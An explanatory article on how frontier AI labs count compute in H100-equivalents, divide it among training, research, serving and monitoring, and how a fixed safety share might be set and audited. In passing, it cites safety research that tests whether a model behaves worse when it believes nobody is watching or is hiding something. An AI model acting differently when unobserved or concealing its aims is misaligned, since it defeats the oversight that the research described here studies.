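# Computing power in frontier AI labs and the share that goes to safety

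## How a lab's computing power is measured and divided

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that develops the most capable AI models; the best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Besides staff and data, these labs depend on compute, the computing power used to build, study and run their models. It comes from specialised chips in large data centres, and different jobs compete for time on those chips. Some of the jobs concern safety, which roughly means the effort to keep AI systems understandable, controllable and unlikely to cause serious harm. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its compute to such work, and people inside and outside the labs have argued since then over whether a lab should reserve a fixed share for it. Such a percentage means little without knowing how the lab counts its chips and classifies the work they do.

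### From chips to H100-equivalents

A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large collection of numbers called weights. To process a sentence, the computer turns the words into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer. Most of the work is therefore matrix multiplication, which means multiplying whole tables of numbers, as Peake explains in *AI Chip Architectures*. AI chips do this faster than ordinary processors because they carry out thousands of multiplications at once. The most common type is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which Nvidia and AMD sell. Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon designs one called Trainium. In conversation, people often call all of these chips GPUs.

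A leading model's weights often do not fit into one chip's memory, and training on one chip would take too long anyway. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* (2026), a German report on an industry benchmark, notes that spreading a training run across many chips can cut it from months on a few machines to days or weeks. Nvidia's largest entry in that benchmark linked 10,240 chips.

Labs usually budget computing power in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour, so a thousand chips running for a day use 24,000 GPU-hours, as do 500 chips running for two days. Labs rent many of their chips, so a GPU-hour also has a price. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the methods paper of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, puts the price of a one-year rental of Nvidia's H100 chip at about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 an hour during 2024.

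Chips differ a great deal in speed, though, so a raw count of GPU-hours mixes unlike things. The common remedy is to express every chip as a number of H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), a public database of estimates, takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second (8-bit numbers are short and quick to compute with), divides it by the same figure for the H100, and multiplies by the number of chips:

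H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ 1,979 trillion)

Google's TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100s and Nvidia's newer GB200 equals 2.53. Amazon's Trainium2, which performs 1,299 trillion operations a second, equals 0.66. Amazon's data-centre campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held roughly 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI counts as 470,000 H100-equivalents. Rental prices follow the same ratio fairly closely. In the August 2025 survey that Epoch AI uses, an H100 cost $1.30 an hour and a GB200 $3.30, so an H100-equivalent hour cost about $1.30 on either chip.

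Peak operations per second are still a theoretical figure, and a poor guide to some kinds of work. Running a finished model (inference) depends heavily on how much memory a chip has and how fast it exchanges data with neighbouring chips, so Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced a second Epoch AI measure that accounts for both. The two measures differ widely. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, over the year to the second quarter of 2026, the world's stock of AI chips grew 2.6 times in 8-bit operations but 4.6 times in capacity to run AI agents. By the new measure, one GB300, a chip from Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation, equals eight H200s from the generation before, according to a Russian trade-press account, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

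The choice of unit alone can change a lab's measured safety share. In a hypothetical small lab with 80 GB300s and 20 older H200s, safety researchers with sole use of the H200s have 20% of the chips. Epoch AI's model of Anthropic's fleet counts an H200 as one H100-equivalent and groups the GB300 with the GB200 at 2.53, which gives the safety team 9% of the compute. On the inference measure it has 3%, though that may be too low, because the GB300 reached only about half its calculated throughput in a test on one real model. Even so, a lab that reports GPU-hours without saying which chips they came from leaves out important information.

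### The uses that compete

A lab's largest single computing jobs are the final training runs for models it means to release. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pre-training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, took up 90 to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Labs have since added other compute-intensive stages: using models to write artificial training data, training smaller models to copy larger ones, building separate models to grade answers, and training the main model at length to reason.

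Before a lab commits to a final training run, it tests its ideas at smaller scale. These experiments might compare two training algorithms or two mixtures of data, and most never lead to a product. Safety researchers also run experiments, so they use the same pool of chips. Epoch AI estimates that research and development, including training, made up about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025, or around $8 billion.

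Labs also use chips to run models for customers, which is called inference and is the use that brings in revenue. Each chatbot question or coding assistant task occupies chips for anywhere from a few seconds to hours.

Labs also run models for their own use. Their engineers give programming work to coding agents, and their researchers run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can or will do. Reinforcement learning needs a great deal of inference as well. A model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the lab adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The chips do the same work during an attempt as when they answer a customer's question, and a single figure for inference would count both together. But *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* argues that the consequences of growing inference depend on whether it serves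 outside users or forms part of a training programme within the lab.

Monitoring also uses computing power. Many labs run classifiers, usually smaller models, that check the main model's inputs and outputs for misuse. The computing power these classifiers need grows with customer use, and a lab cannot easily switch them off to free chips for other work without losing the protection.

Some capacity is idle at any given moment. Labs keep spare machines in case others fail, some machines are down for repair, and newly delivered racks are not yet in use.

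### An invented budget

Labs have published very little about how they split their compute, so the most useful breakdown for learning the categories is a hypothetical one in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which shows what a lab's public disclosure might look like. Dean and Larsen work with the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and they want labs to slow down by moving compute away from capability research, which aims to make models do more or do it more cheaply. Under their scheme, the lab would log every job with its GPU-hours, chip type and purpose, and an outside auditor would check the result. One sample entry is a research job of 96,000 GPU-hours on GB200 chips, or about 243,000 H100-equivalent hours at Epoch AI's ratio.

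The numbers in the example belong to no actual company:

| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, then reused for training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Capability research | 64% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The 2% covers customer sessions whose output the lab later feeds into training. These GPU-hours both serve customers and produce training data, and the proposal's website adds them to capability research for a combined 66%. Dean and Larsen don't list internal inference separately but split it by purpose. A coding agent building the next model counts as capability research, while one helping with a safety experiment counts as "other research", their category for work with minimal effect on capabilities. The blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), treats other research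 as equivalent to safety research, and the arithmetic below does the same.

What, then, is this imaginary lab's safety share? The plain answer is 4%. A spokesman who preferred a higher number could point out that customers' chips were never available for research, and divide by research compute alone. That total is 64 plus 4, or 68, and 4 of 68 is 5.9%. He could also argue that classifiers exist for the sake of safety, which would bring the figure to 8% of all compute. All of these are correct, and the log supports a few more:

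| What counts as safety | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Other research (4) | All compute (100) | 4.0% |
| Other research (4) | All compute except idle (93) | 4.3% |
| Other research (4) | Research compute (68) | 5.9% |
| Other research and classifiers (8) | All compute (100) | 8.0% |
| Other research and classifiers (8) | Research compute and classifiers (72) | 11.1% |

The highest figure is nearly three times the lowest, with no chip changing hands.

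The safety share can also change differently over time depending on which total it is measured against. Suppose the lab cut capability research from 64% to 19% of its compute and sold the freed capacity to customers. Safety research would have the same compute as before, still 4% of the whole, but its share of research compute would rise from 5.9% to 17.4% because research compute would have shrunk to 23% of the whole. Larsen and Dean give a second example budget in which capability research does fall to 19%, but other research and classifiers rise to 11% each. The safety share there is 11% of all compute and 36.7% of research compute. The share of research compute is the better measure of the balance between safety and capability work, while the share of all compute better shows how much computing safety researchers have. A figure in H100-equivalent hours shows that amount best.

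### Which work counts as safety

Safety research is work meant to make AI systems understandable, controllable and unlikely to cause serious harm. An example is testing whether a model behaves worse when given signs that nobody is watching. Capability research is work meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things with fewer resources. An example is looking for a training method that reaches the same test scores with half the GPU-hours.

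Much work advances both aims and so counts as mixed. For example, training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it easier to control and also makes it a better product that more people will pay for.

Mixed work doesn't clearly belong in one category of a budget like the one above, so whoever draws up the budget needs a rule for classifying it. Dean and Larsen count anything with a positive effect on capabilities as capability work, whatever it does for safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, argue for a similar approach. They think the boundary is too fuzzy to classify work accurately, and they would rather mislabel harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. They also ignore activities that need little compute, since misclassifying them hardly changes the total. The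 rule suits their purpose, which is to restrict capability work in a way that companies cannot dodge by renaming projects, but it will tend to underestimate how much a lab does for safety.

The more mixed work a lab does, the more Dean and Larsen's rule lowers its safety share. If 6 of the 64 points of capability research in the invented budget were mixed, a lab that credited them to safety would report 10 of 68 points, or 14.7% of research compute, compared with 5.9% under Dean and Larsen's rule.

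### Reading a quoted share

The meaning of a figure such as "10% of our compute goes to safety" depends on the total used. The main question is whether that total is research compute or all compute, but it can also be unclear which chips count as the lab's. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also run on services that cloud companies operate, and the labs may be unable to switch those chips to research. Epoch AI says that including or excluding them could change its estimates by 10 to 25%. Google DeepMind's total is hard to define for a different reason, which is that DeepMind is one division of a company with many other uses for chips. Epoch AI's rough guess is that DeepMind had about half of Google's AI compute in 2025. If so, a given amount of safety work would take up about twice as large a share of DeepMind's AI compute as of Google's.

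The measurement period matters because fleets grow quickly. By Epoch AI's central estimates, OpenAI had 384,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. A fixed block of 50,000 would have been 13% of the first fleet and under 3% of the second. Short periods can also mislead, because the safety share can dip during the weeks of a large training run even if the safety team keeps all its chips. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks, which would make such swings visible, while a yearly average would smooth them out.

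Finally, the measured safety share depends on who classifies the work. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that labs report AI research, safety research and outside inference separately, and that auditors verify the labels. Anthropic measured its own safety share in July 2026. A lab that measures itself has reason to count mixed work as safety, and a campaigner for slower AI development has reason not to, so a quoted share should come with the rule used to classify the work.

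## Why computing power is scarce inside frontier labs

The leading labs have added chips very quickly since 2023, but they still have fewer than their staff and customers could use. If they had more than enough, they would not need to argue about the share that goes to safety.

### What the labs have and what they spend

OpenAI is the only frontier lab to have published its capacity year by year, and it did so in terms of electrical power: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts such disclosures into H100-equivalents and fills the gaps with financial filings and analysts' estimates. For December 2025 it gives these figures:

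| Lab | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead.

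Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI accounted for 10 to 15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that all five frontier labs together probably accounted for less than half. Much of the rest probably runs smaller developers' models and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for social media feeds.

Spending on compute has grown as fast as the labs' computing fleets. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic, which started from much less, spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. It puts the growth in spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

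### What Anthropic's prospectus shows

In October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public. Compute is its biggest expense, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks the bill down further. The last two rows are the magazine's own estimates:

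| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude (at most) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use (at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Research and development therefore took about two thirds of Anthropic's compute spending in early 2026, up from about half a year earlier.

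Anthropic's accounts don't list safety spending separately. The three main cost categories are serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing, so the cost of the chips that its safety researchers use is included somewhere in the $5.93 billion. If those chips accounted for a twentieth of that amount, they would have cost nearly $300 million in six months, but investors couldn't confirm or rule out that figure from the accounts. Anthropic also doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving.

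### Why money does not end the shortage

Anthropic has about $131 billion in cash and has committed to roughly $800 billion of compute, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Even so, Anthropic told investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", and Mowshowitz expects it to need more compute than it has committed to.

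Computing power is scarce mainly because new capacity takes a long time to bring into use. In a May 2026 letter asking the leaders of Congress to secure compute for the government, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote that models improve within months but "fielding new compute takes much longer" (Lehane, 2026). OpenAI would gain from the policy he was lobbying for, but delivery schedules support his claim. A chip can't be used until it has memory, a rack, a building and a power supply, and a delay in any of them holds up the rest. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in 2025 that installation took about three months after delivery, although it later cut that to weeks. The wait for chips and buildings is longer. Anthropic links its 2026 revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier. Its first AMD chips will arrive in 2027, and it expects some of the Google-designed chips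 it has ordered to arrive only between 2028 and 2031.

A lab must therefore guess its needs more than a year ahead. If it guesses too high, it still has to pay. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon, for example, set minimum payments regardless of use. If it guesses too low, it has to buy short-term capacity, usually at a higher price per unit. Epoch AI reports that the price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% in early 2026 and names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely causes. Anthropic agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025.

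For now the two labs can outbid other users of chips. Together they held an estimated 15 to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, they would hold about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. After that they could grow little faster than the chip industry, and to keep quadrupling, the industry's annual spending, already near $1 trillion, would have to more than double each year. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, but it suggests that the shortage will outlast the current round of contracts.

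When a lab uses chips it already has for research, it gives up the revenue they could earn from customers. Dividing Anthropic's revenue by its serving costs in the table above gives a rough estimate of that revenue. Each dollar of compute that served paying customers brought in $1.14 in the first half of 2025 and $6.84 a year later. These are averages, and the next GPU-hour sold might earn less, but with customers waiting it would probably still earn a good deal. A research team that kept a block of chips in 2026 therefore cost Anthropic much more revenue than the same team in 2025. The company evidently thinks this is worthwhile, since it raised the research share over the same year.

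### How labs share out the chips

Epoch AI estimates that most of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs, and it sees the same pattern at other labs. Denain and Wu examined new evidence after two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public. They likewise describe the final run as only the last step of a long exploration, which includes training whole models that the company never releases.

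Safety teams share experimental compute with a lab's other researchers, and demand for it is never fully met. A final training run has a planned size and end date, but researchers can always think of another experiment. Coding agents now add to the demand. Epoch AI estimates that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of these agents was recently doubling roughly every month.

Labs have said little publicly about how they divide computing power between teams. Anthropic describes its fleet as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so a chip can in principle move from serving customers to training to a safety experiment. The closest thing to an inside account is from Ted Moskovitz, who leads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* reports that he described his team's job as working out "how to turn compute into smarter models", and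 much of that job is reducing uncertainty before the company uses the compute.

A lab that works this way will tend to favour projects whose payoff it can forecast. A capability team can run a small experiment, show that scores rise predictably with scale, and use that result to ask for more chips. A safety team that wants chips to find out whether a model is hiding something may have no such forecast to support its request. That could put safety requests at a disadvantage even where managers are sympathetic. Labs can also refuse requests outright, as OpenAI reportedly did with its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable AI.

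### Progress as a product of labour and compute

How much a lab loses by giving up chips depends on how well its staff can make up for them. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has proposed a simple model, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, sets out as follows:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Software progress here means gains from better methods rather than larger training runs. Labour includes people and the AI systems that do research. Researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, and research compute runs the tests. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the exponents set how much each input matters. Because the exponents add to 1, doubling both inputs doubles progress.

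If a lab doubles its research compute and changes nothing else, progress rises by a factor of 2^0.45, or 1.37. If it instead gets ten times the labour with the same chips, progress rises by a factor of 10^0.55, or about 3.5. That is nearly two thirds less than a tenfold rise, because tests have to wait for chips.

The model also shows why better AI assistants make the shortage worse. With ten times the labour, an additional GPU-hour is worth 3.5 times as much to the lab, because there are many more good ideas to test. The same would hold for safety research if AI agents did a large part of it.

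If the pace of capability progress scales with compute to the power of 0.45, then moving a fifth of the compute used for capability research to safety, without moving any staff, would slow progress to about 90% of its former pace (0.8^0.45).

Other estimates fit the formula reasonably well. In a July research note from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the author guessed that Anthropic's overall research would run at twice its normal speed once its researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. The formula gives a speed-up of 3.5^0.55, or 1.99. "Productive" needs a strict definition here, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests one. AI makes employees four times as productive if the company would be equally happy to give up AI and have every technical employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and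 thinking. By that definition, people who only write code four times as fast are much less than four times as productive.

The model's weakest part is its assumption that labour can easily replace chips. Under the model, a lab that lost half its research compute could keep up its pace with 1.76 times the labour, and could offset the next halving by multiplying its labour by 1.76 again. But Tadepalli himself writes that researchers without compute cannot find out which of their ideas work, and that without researchers there is nothing worth running on the compute. If the two inputs depend on each other that closely, a team short of chips would do worse than the model predicts.

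### How much compute explains of Anthropic's acceleration

METR later studied the question inside Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff interviewed some fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

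The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, though METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed, with considerable uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

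Employees reported much larger gains. In informal polls, they estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model as they would be without AI, which would mean nearly four times the progress under Greenblatt's formula. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't produce an equal gain for the company.

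Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to speed up AI development.

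Tadepalli thinks 80% is too much credit for AI. He points out that METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but not in the compute that runs experiments. If AI makes researchers twice as productive, they have twice as many ideas to test, and a sensible lab will double its research compute to match. In the formula, the extra labour then multiplies progress by 1.46 and the extra compute multiplies it by 1.37, for a combined factor of 2. On a logarithmic scale, AI gets 55% of the credit and compute gets 45%. Applied to METR's 80%, this split gives 44% for AI, 36% for research compute and 20% for neither, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of Tadepalli's post.

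The argument depends on each additional chip costing the lab about the same as the last, which the shortage makes doubtful. To get extra research compute, the lab has to take it from customers or training runs, or turn to an expensive short-term market. Tadepalli acknowledges this but calculates that AI's share gets back to 80% only if the cost of additional compute rises about 2.5 times with every doubling. The cost surely rose in 2026, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it rose that steeply.

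The prospectus allows a partial test of Tadepalli's argument. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold, while its total compute spending grew less than fourfold. The company therefore did shift resources towards research, as the argument predicts. But the fivefold figure includes final training runs, as well as the cost of running Claude for staff, which the model counts as labour. Anthropic's compute spending also grew about fourfold a year during much of METR's baseline period, yet the pace of progress did not double each year then. Some of the growth in compute probably offsets the rising difficulty of finding improvements. Research compute very likely accounts for a sizeable part of the faster progress, but the 36% figure is derived from the model's assumptions rather than measured.

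Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets it when progress runs at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate and the cause is plausibly AI rather than growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has already met the threshold. If Tadepalli is right about the cause, that conclusion is less secure, and limits on research compute would slow AI development more than METR's 80% suggests, because a lab could no longer add the chips that its faster researchers need.

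### How much research needs few chips

A study of past discoveries gives some reason to doubt that such limits would have much effect. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was. He then asked how many would have been possible under a cap.

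A cap of eight H100 chips would still have allowed about half of the 36 innovations Barnett studied, as would a cap on total operations equal to what it took to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The developers of the transformer, which underlies nearly all current language models, trained all the models in their paper on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a model, though some briefly needed many chips at once. Barnett concluded that caps alone would be unlikely to slow innovation dramatically.

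But he acknowledges that his method leaves out much of what labs use their chips for. The papers seldom report the failed experiments that came before the successful ones, and they often omit the later, larger tests of whether an idea works at scale. The sample covers only pre-training and only open models, so it misses whatever OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind discovered in private.

Counting innovations also treats each one as equally valuable. Epoch AI gives the example of multi-query attention, a technique that reduces the memory a model needs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem, so its benefits became obvious only as models grew. Epoch AI has also suggested that a few such scale-dependent changes may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency. If so, the half of Barnett's list that would still have been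 possible under a cap could represent much less than half of the progress.

The compute needed per innovation is also rising. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of computation, Barnett found that the number of operations grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s, which is less than 0.1% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Since a single innovation needs so small a share, frontier labs probably use up their chips by trying many ideas at once and testing the best of them at full size.

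Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes this gap as a huge handicap for the two smaller spenders that makes experiments harder to run. Yet in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. Part of the explanation may be distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one and so benefits from another lab's experiments.

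## The case for reserving a fixed share for safety

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper cites estimates that only 1 to 3% of scientific publications on AI dealt with safety. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton helped develop the methods behind today's AI, and their 23 co-authors included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The journal *Science* published the paper in May 2024.

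The call is for a third of research budgets, not a third of compute. Those budgets also pay for salaries, data and grants, so a lab could reach one third by hiring many safety researchers and still not give them enough chips. Bengio and colleagues also wrote that training bigger models with more computing power can advance capabilities but would not solve the open problems in safety. Their list of problems is broader than what labs usually count as safety research, since it includes reducing bias and defending society against AI-enabled attacks. If the same fraction were applied to compute, it would have come to about $2 billion for Anthropic in the first half of 2026, when the company spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use.

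### What competition does to safety budgets

Without a reserved share, a lab's safety team has to compete for chips with paying customers, who brought Anthropic nearly $7 for each dollar of compute in early 2026, and with capability experiments that could give the lab a lead over rivals. Managers may decide in the team's favour this quarter, but it has to compete again next quarter, when a rival may have just released a better model. If the lab reserves a share, managers still choose which safety projects get the chips, but they no longer decide each time whether safety gets any, so the team can plan experiments that take a year.

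There is little outside evidence on how safety fares in these contests. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made a rough count of staff and concluded that investment in safety roles looked like "a rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems. The estimate comes from an opinion column and covers staff rather than chips.

A lab that wants to reserve a share for safety also has to worry about its competitors. Each week that a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers, as Rodriguez explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026). Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter, "Pacing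 the Frontier", stating that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (reprinted on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that commercial incentives can set off a race to the bottom.

AI companies can slow down despite competitive pressure. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for some weeks in 2026 to tighten security, and Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. But these were one-off decisions by companies near the front of the field, while a reserved share would take computing power from other work every week.

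Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate that a lab that shifts a fifth of its capability compute to safety would progress at 90% of its previous pace. After a year, it would be about five weeks behind if its rivals changed nothing. If every lab has to follow the same rule, they all slow down in about the same proportion and keep their relative positions. Bengio and colleagues write that without better safety methods, developers must either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind competitors who accept more risk. A rule that applied to every lab would ease this dilemma.

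A floor removes the penalty only among the labs it binds. The usual objection to slowing down is that an American law would not bind Chinese labs. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. It thinks the lead is more secure than it looks, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped altogether. Compared with these margins, losing five weeks a year is modest, though a much larger floor would slow American labs more.

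All of this supports a binding rule of some kind, but not necessarily one about compute. The AI Futures Project would prefer limits on risk if a government could run them well, but it sees practical advantages in compute shares. Auditors can measure them, and they apply to every company equally, so a government has less room to punish a company it dislikes. Bribery is also easier to prove when officials ignore a breach of a compute share than when they judge risk too leniently. A reserved share also supports research that may take years to produce results, whereas a monthly limit on risk mainly rewards whatever lowers risk that month.

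### Seventy per cent for customers, 25% for safety

*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, turned these ideas into a concrete proposal. The group wrote it in less than a week, in response to the employees' letter, and calls its suggestions tentative. A lab that takes compute away from capability research can use the chips to earn money or to study the risks of its own systems, and the proposal requires some of each.

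Under the group's proposal, at least 70% of a lab's compute would go to inference for outside customers, and at least 25% to safety research that the lab makes public. That leaves at most 5% for capability research, including the final training runs. The group notes that the customer minimum alone would slow development, as would a high enough safety minimum. It recommends combining the two because labs would keep most of their revenue while safety research grows.

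The 70% comes with restrictions, because customer traffic can be used for training. For instance, a lab could let an outside company generate training data on its chips and then buy that data. Under the proposal, labs would agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from anyone else.

A lab could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to AI safety nonprofits. This might be the quickest way to comply for a lab with few safety researchers. The amounts would be large. A quarter of Anthropic's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 is about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost $3.4 billion a year to rent at the August 2025 price of $1.30 per chip per hour.

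The group suggests starting with a floor of around 5% rather than 25%. It says this is low enough that little harm would follow even if labs used the whole share for capabilities. Regulators would adjust the rules until the floor seemed to produce safety research without too much capability research, and only then raise it. The group also asks the government and the labs to try out a floor of 5 to 20% now, before any law requires one.

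### Publication in place of a definition

The obvious way to cheat would be to label capability research as safety research. An auditor would struggle to catch this, because the lab knows far more about its own projects and much of the work mixes the two. The AI Futures Project proposes that the lab publish the results and code of everything it runs on the safety compute, and that the auditor check whether it has done so, rather than whether the work is really safety research. It credits the idea to Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic.

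Suppose a lab uses part of its safety compute to look for more efficient ways to train models, and finds one that needs 10% fewer GPU-hours. Under the rule, it has to publish the method. Its competitors copy the code and soon make the same saving without doing the search themselves. The lab has paid for all the experiments and gained no lead. If it had run them on the 5% of compute that it may use in private, it could have kept the method to itself. The lab therefore does better to use its private compute for capability work and its public compute for safety research, where it loses much less by sharing. Publication also lets outsiders read the code and notice flagrant abuse.

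The incentive is weaker than it first appears, because the lab must run public projects on those chips anyway and gives up only safety research when it runs a capability experiment instead. It also benefits from cheaper training, though its rivals do too. That is probably a bad trade for the leading lab, which has the most to lose by sharing, but a lab that is behind or already releases its models openly might gladly accept it. If several labs did, they would in effect run a joint capability programme on a pool of chips up to five times the size of their private allowance. This is a good reason to begin with a small floor and watch what the labs publish.

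Stricter publication rules make the floor easier to enforce, but the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they can also make safety research less relevant. The most useful safety experiments often involve the methods a lab uses for its real products. If every experiment must become public, the lab may keep its production code and newest algorithms out of safety work for fear of leaking them. Its safety researchers would then study older or simpler systems, and their findings might not carry over to the lab's current ones.

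As a compromise, the group would require publication by default but allow exceptions. Labs could withhold some kinds of code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, if the auditors had approved those exceptions in advance. Researchers could ask for further redactions case by case. The auditors would see the full records and make sure any capability gains were still published. But this brings back some of the judgement that publication was supposed to replace, because auditors would have to recognise a capability gain before they could insist on its release.

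Because Chinese labs can read whatever American labs publish, the group limits the rule to safety research in a purely American scheme. In an international agreement, it would want labs to publish all their AI research.

The AI Futures Project describes one competitive alternative. Labs would keep their safety work private, and auditors would check that it was safety work and estimate how much the lab's main models could gain from it. Regulators would then adjust the floor according to those gains.

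Even with publication, the group expects some safety research to speed up capabilities. In its forecasts, it assumes that spending 25% of compute on safety helps capability research as much as giving it another 5% of all compute. This would in effect double the lab's capability effort from 5% to 10%.

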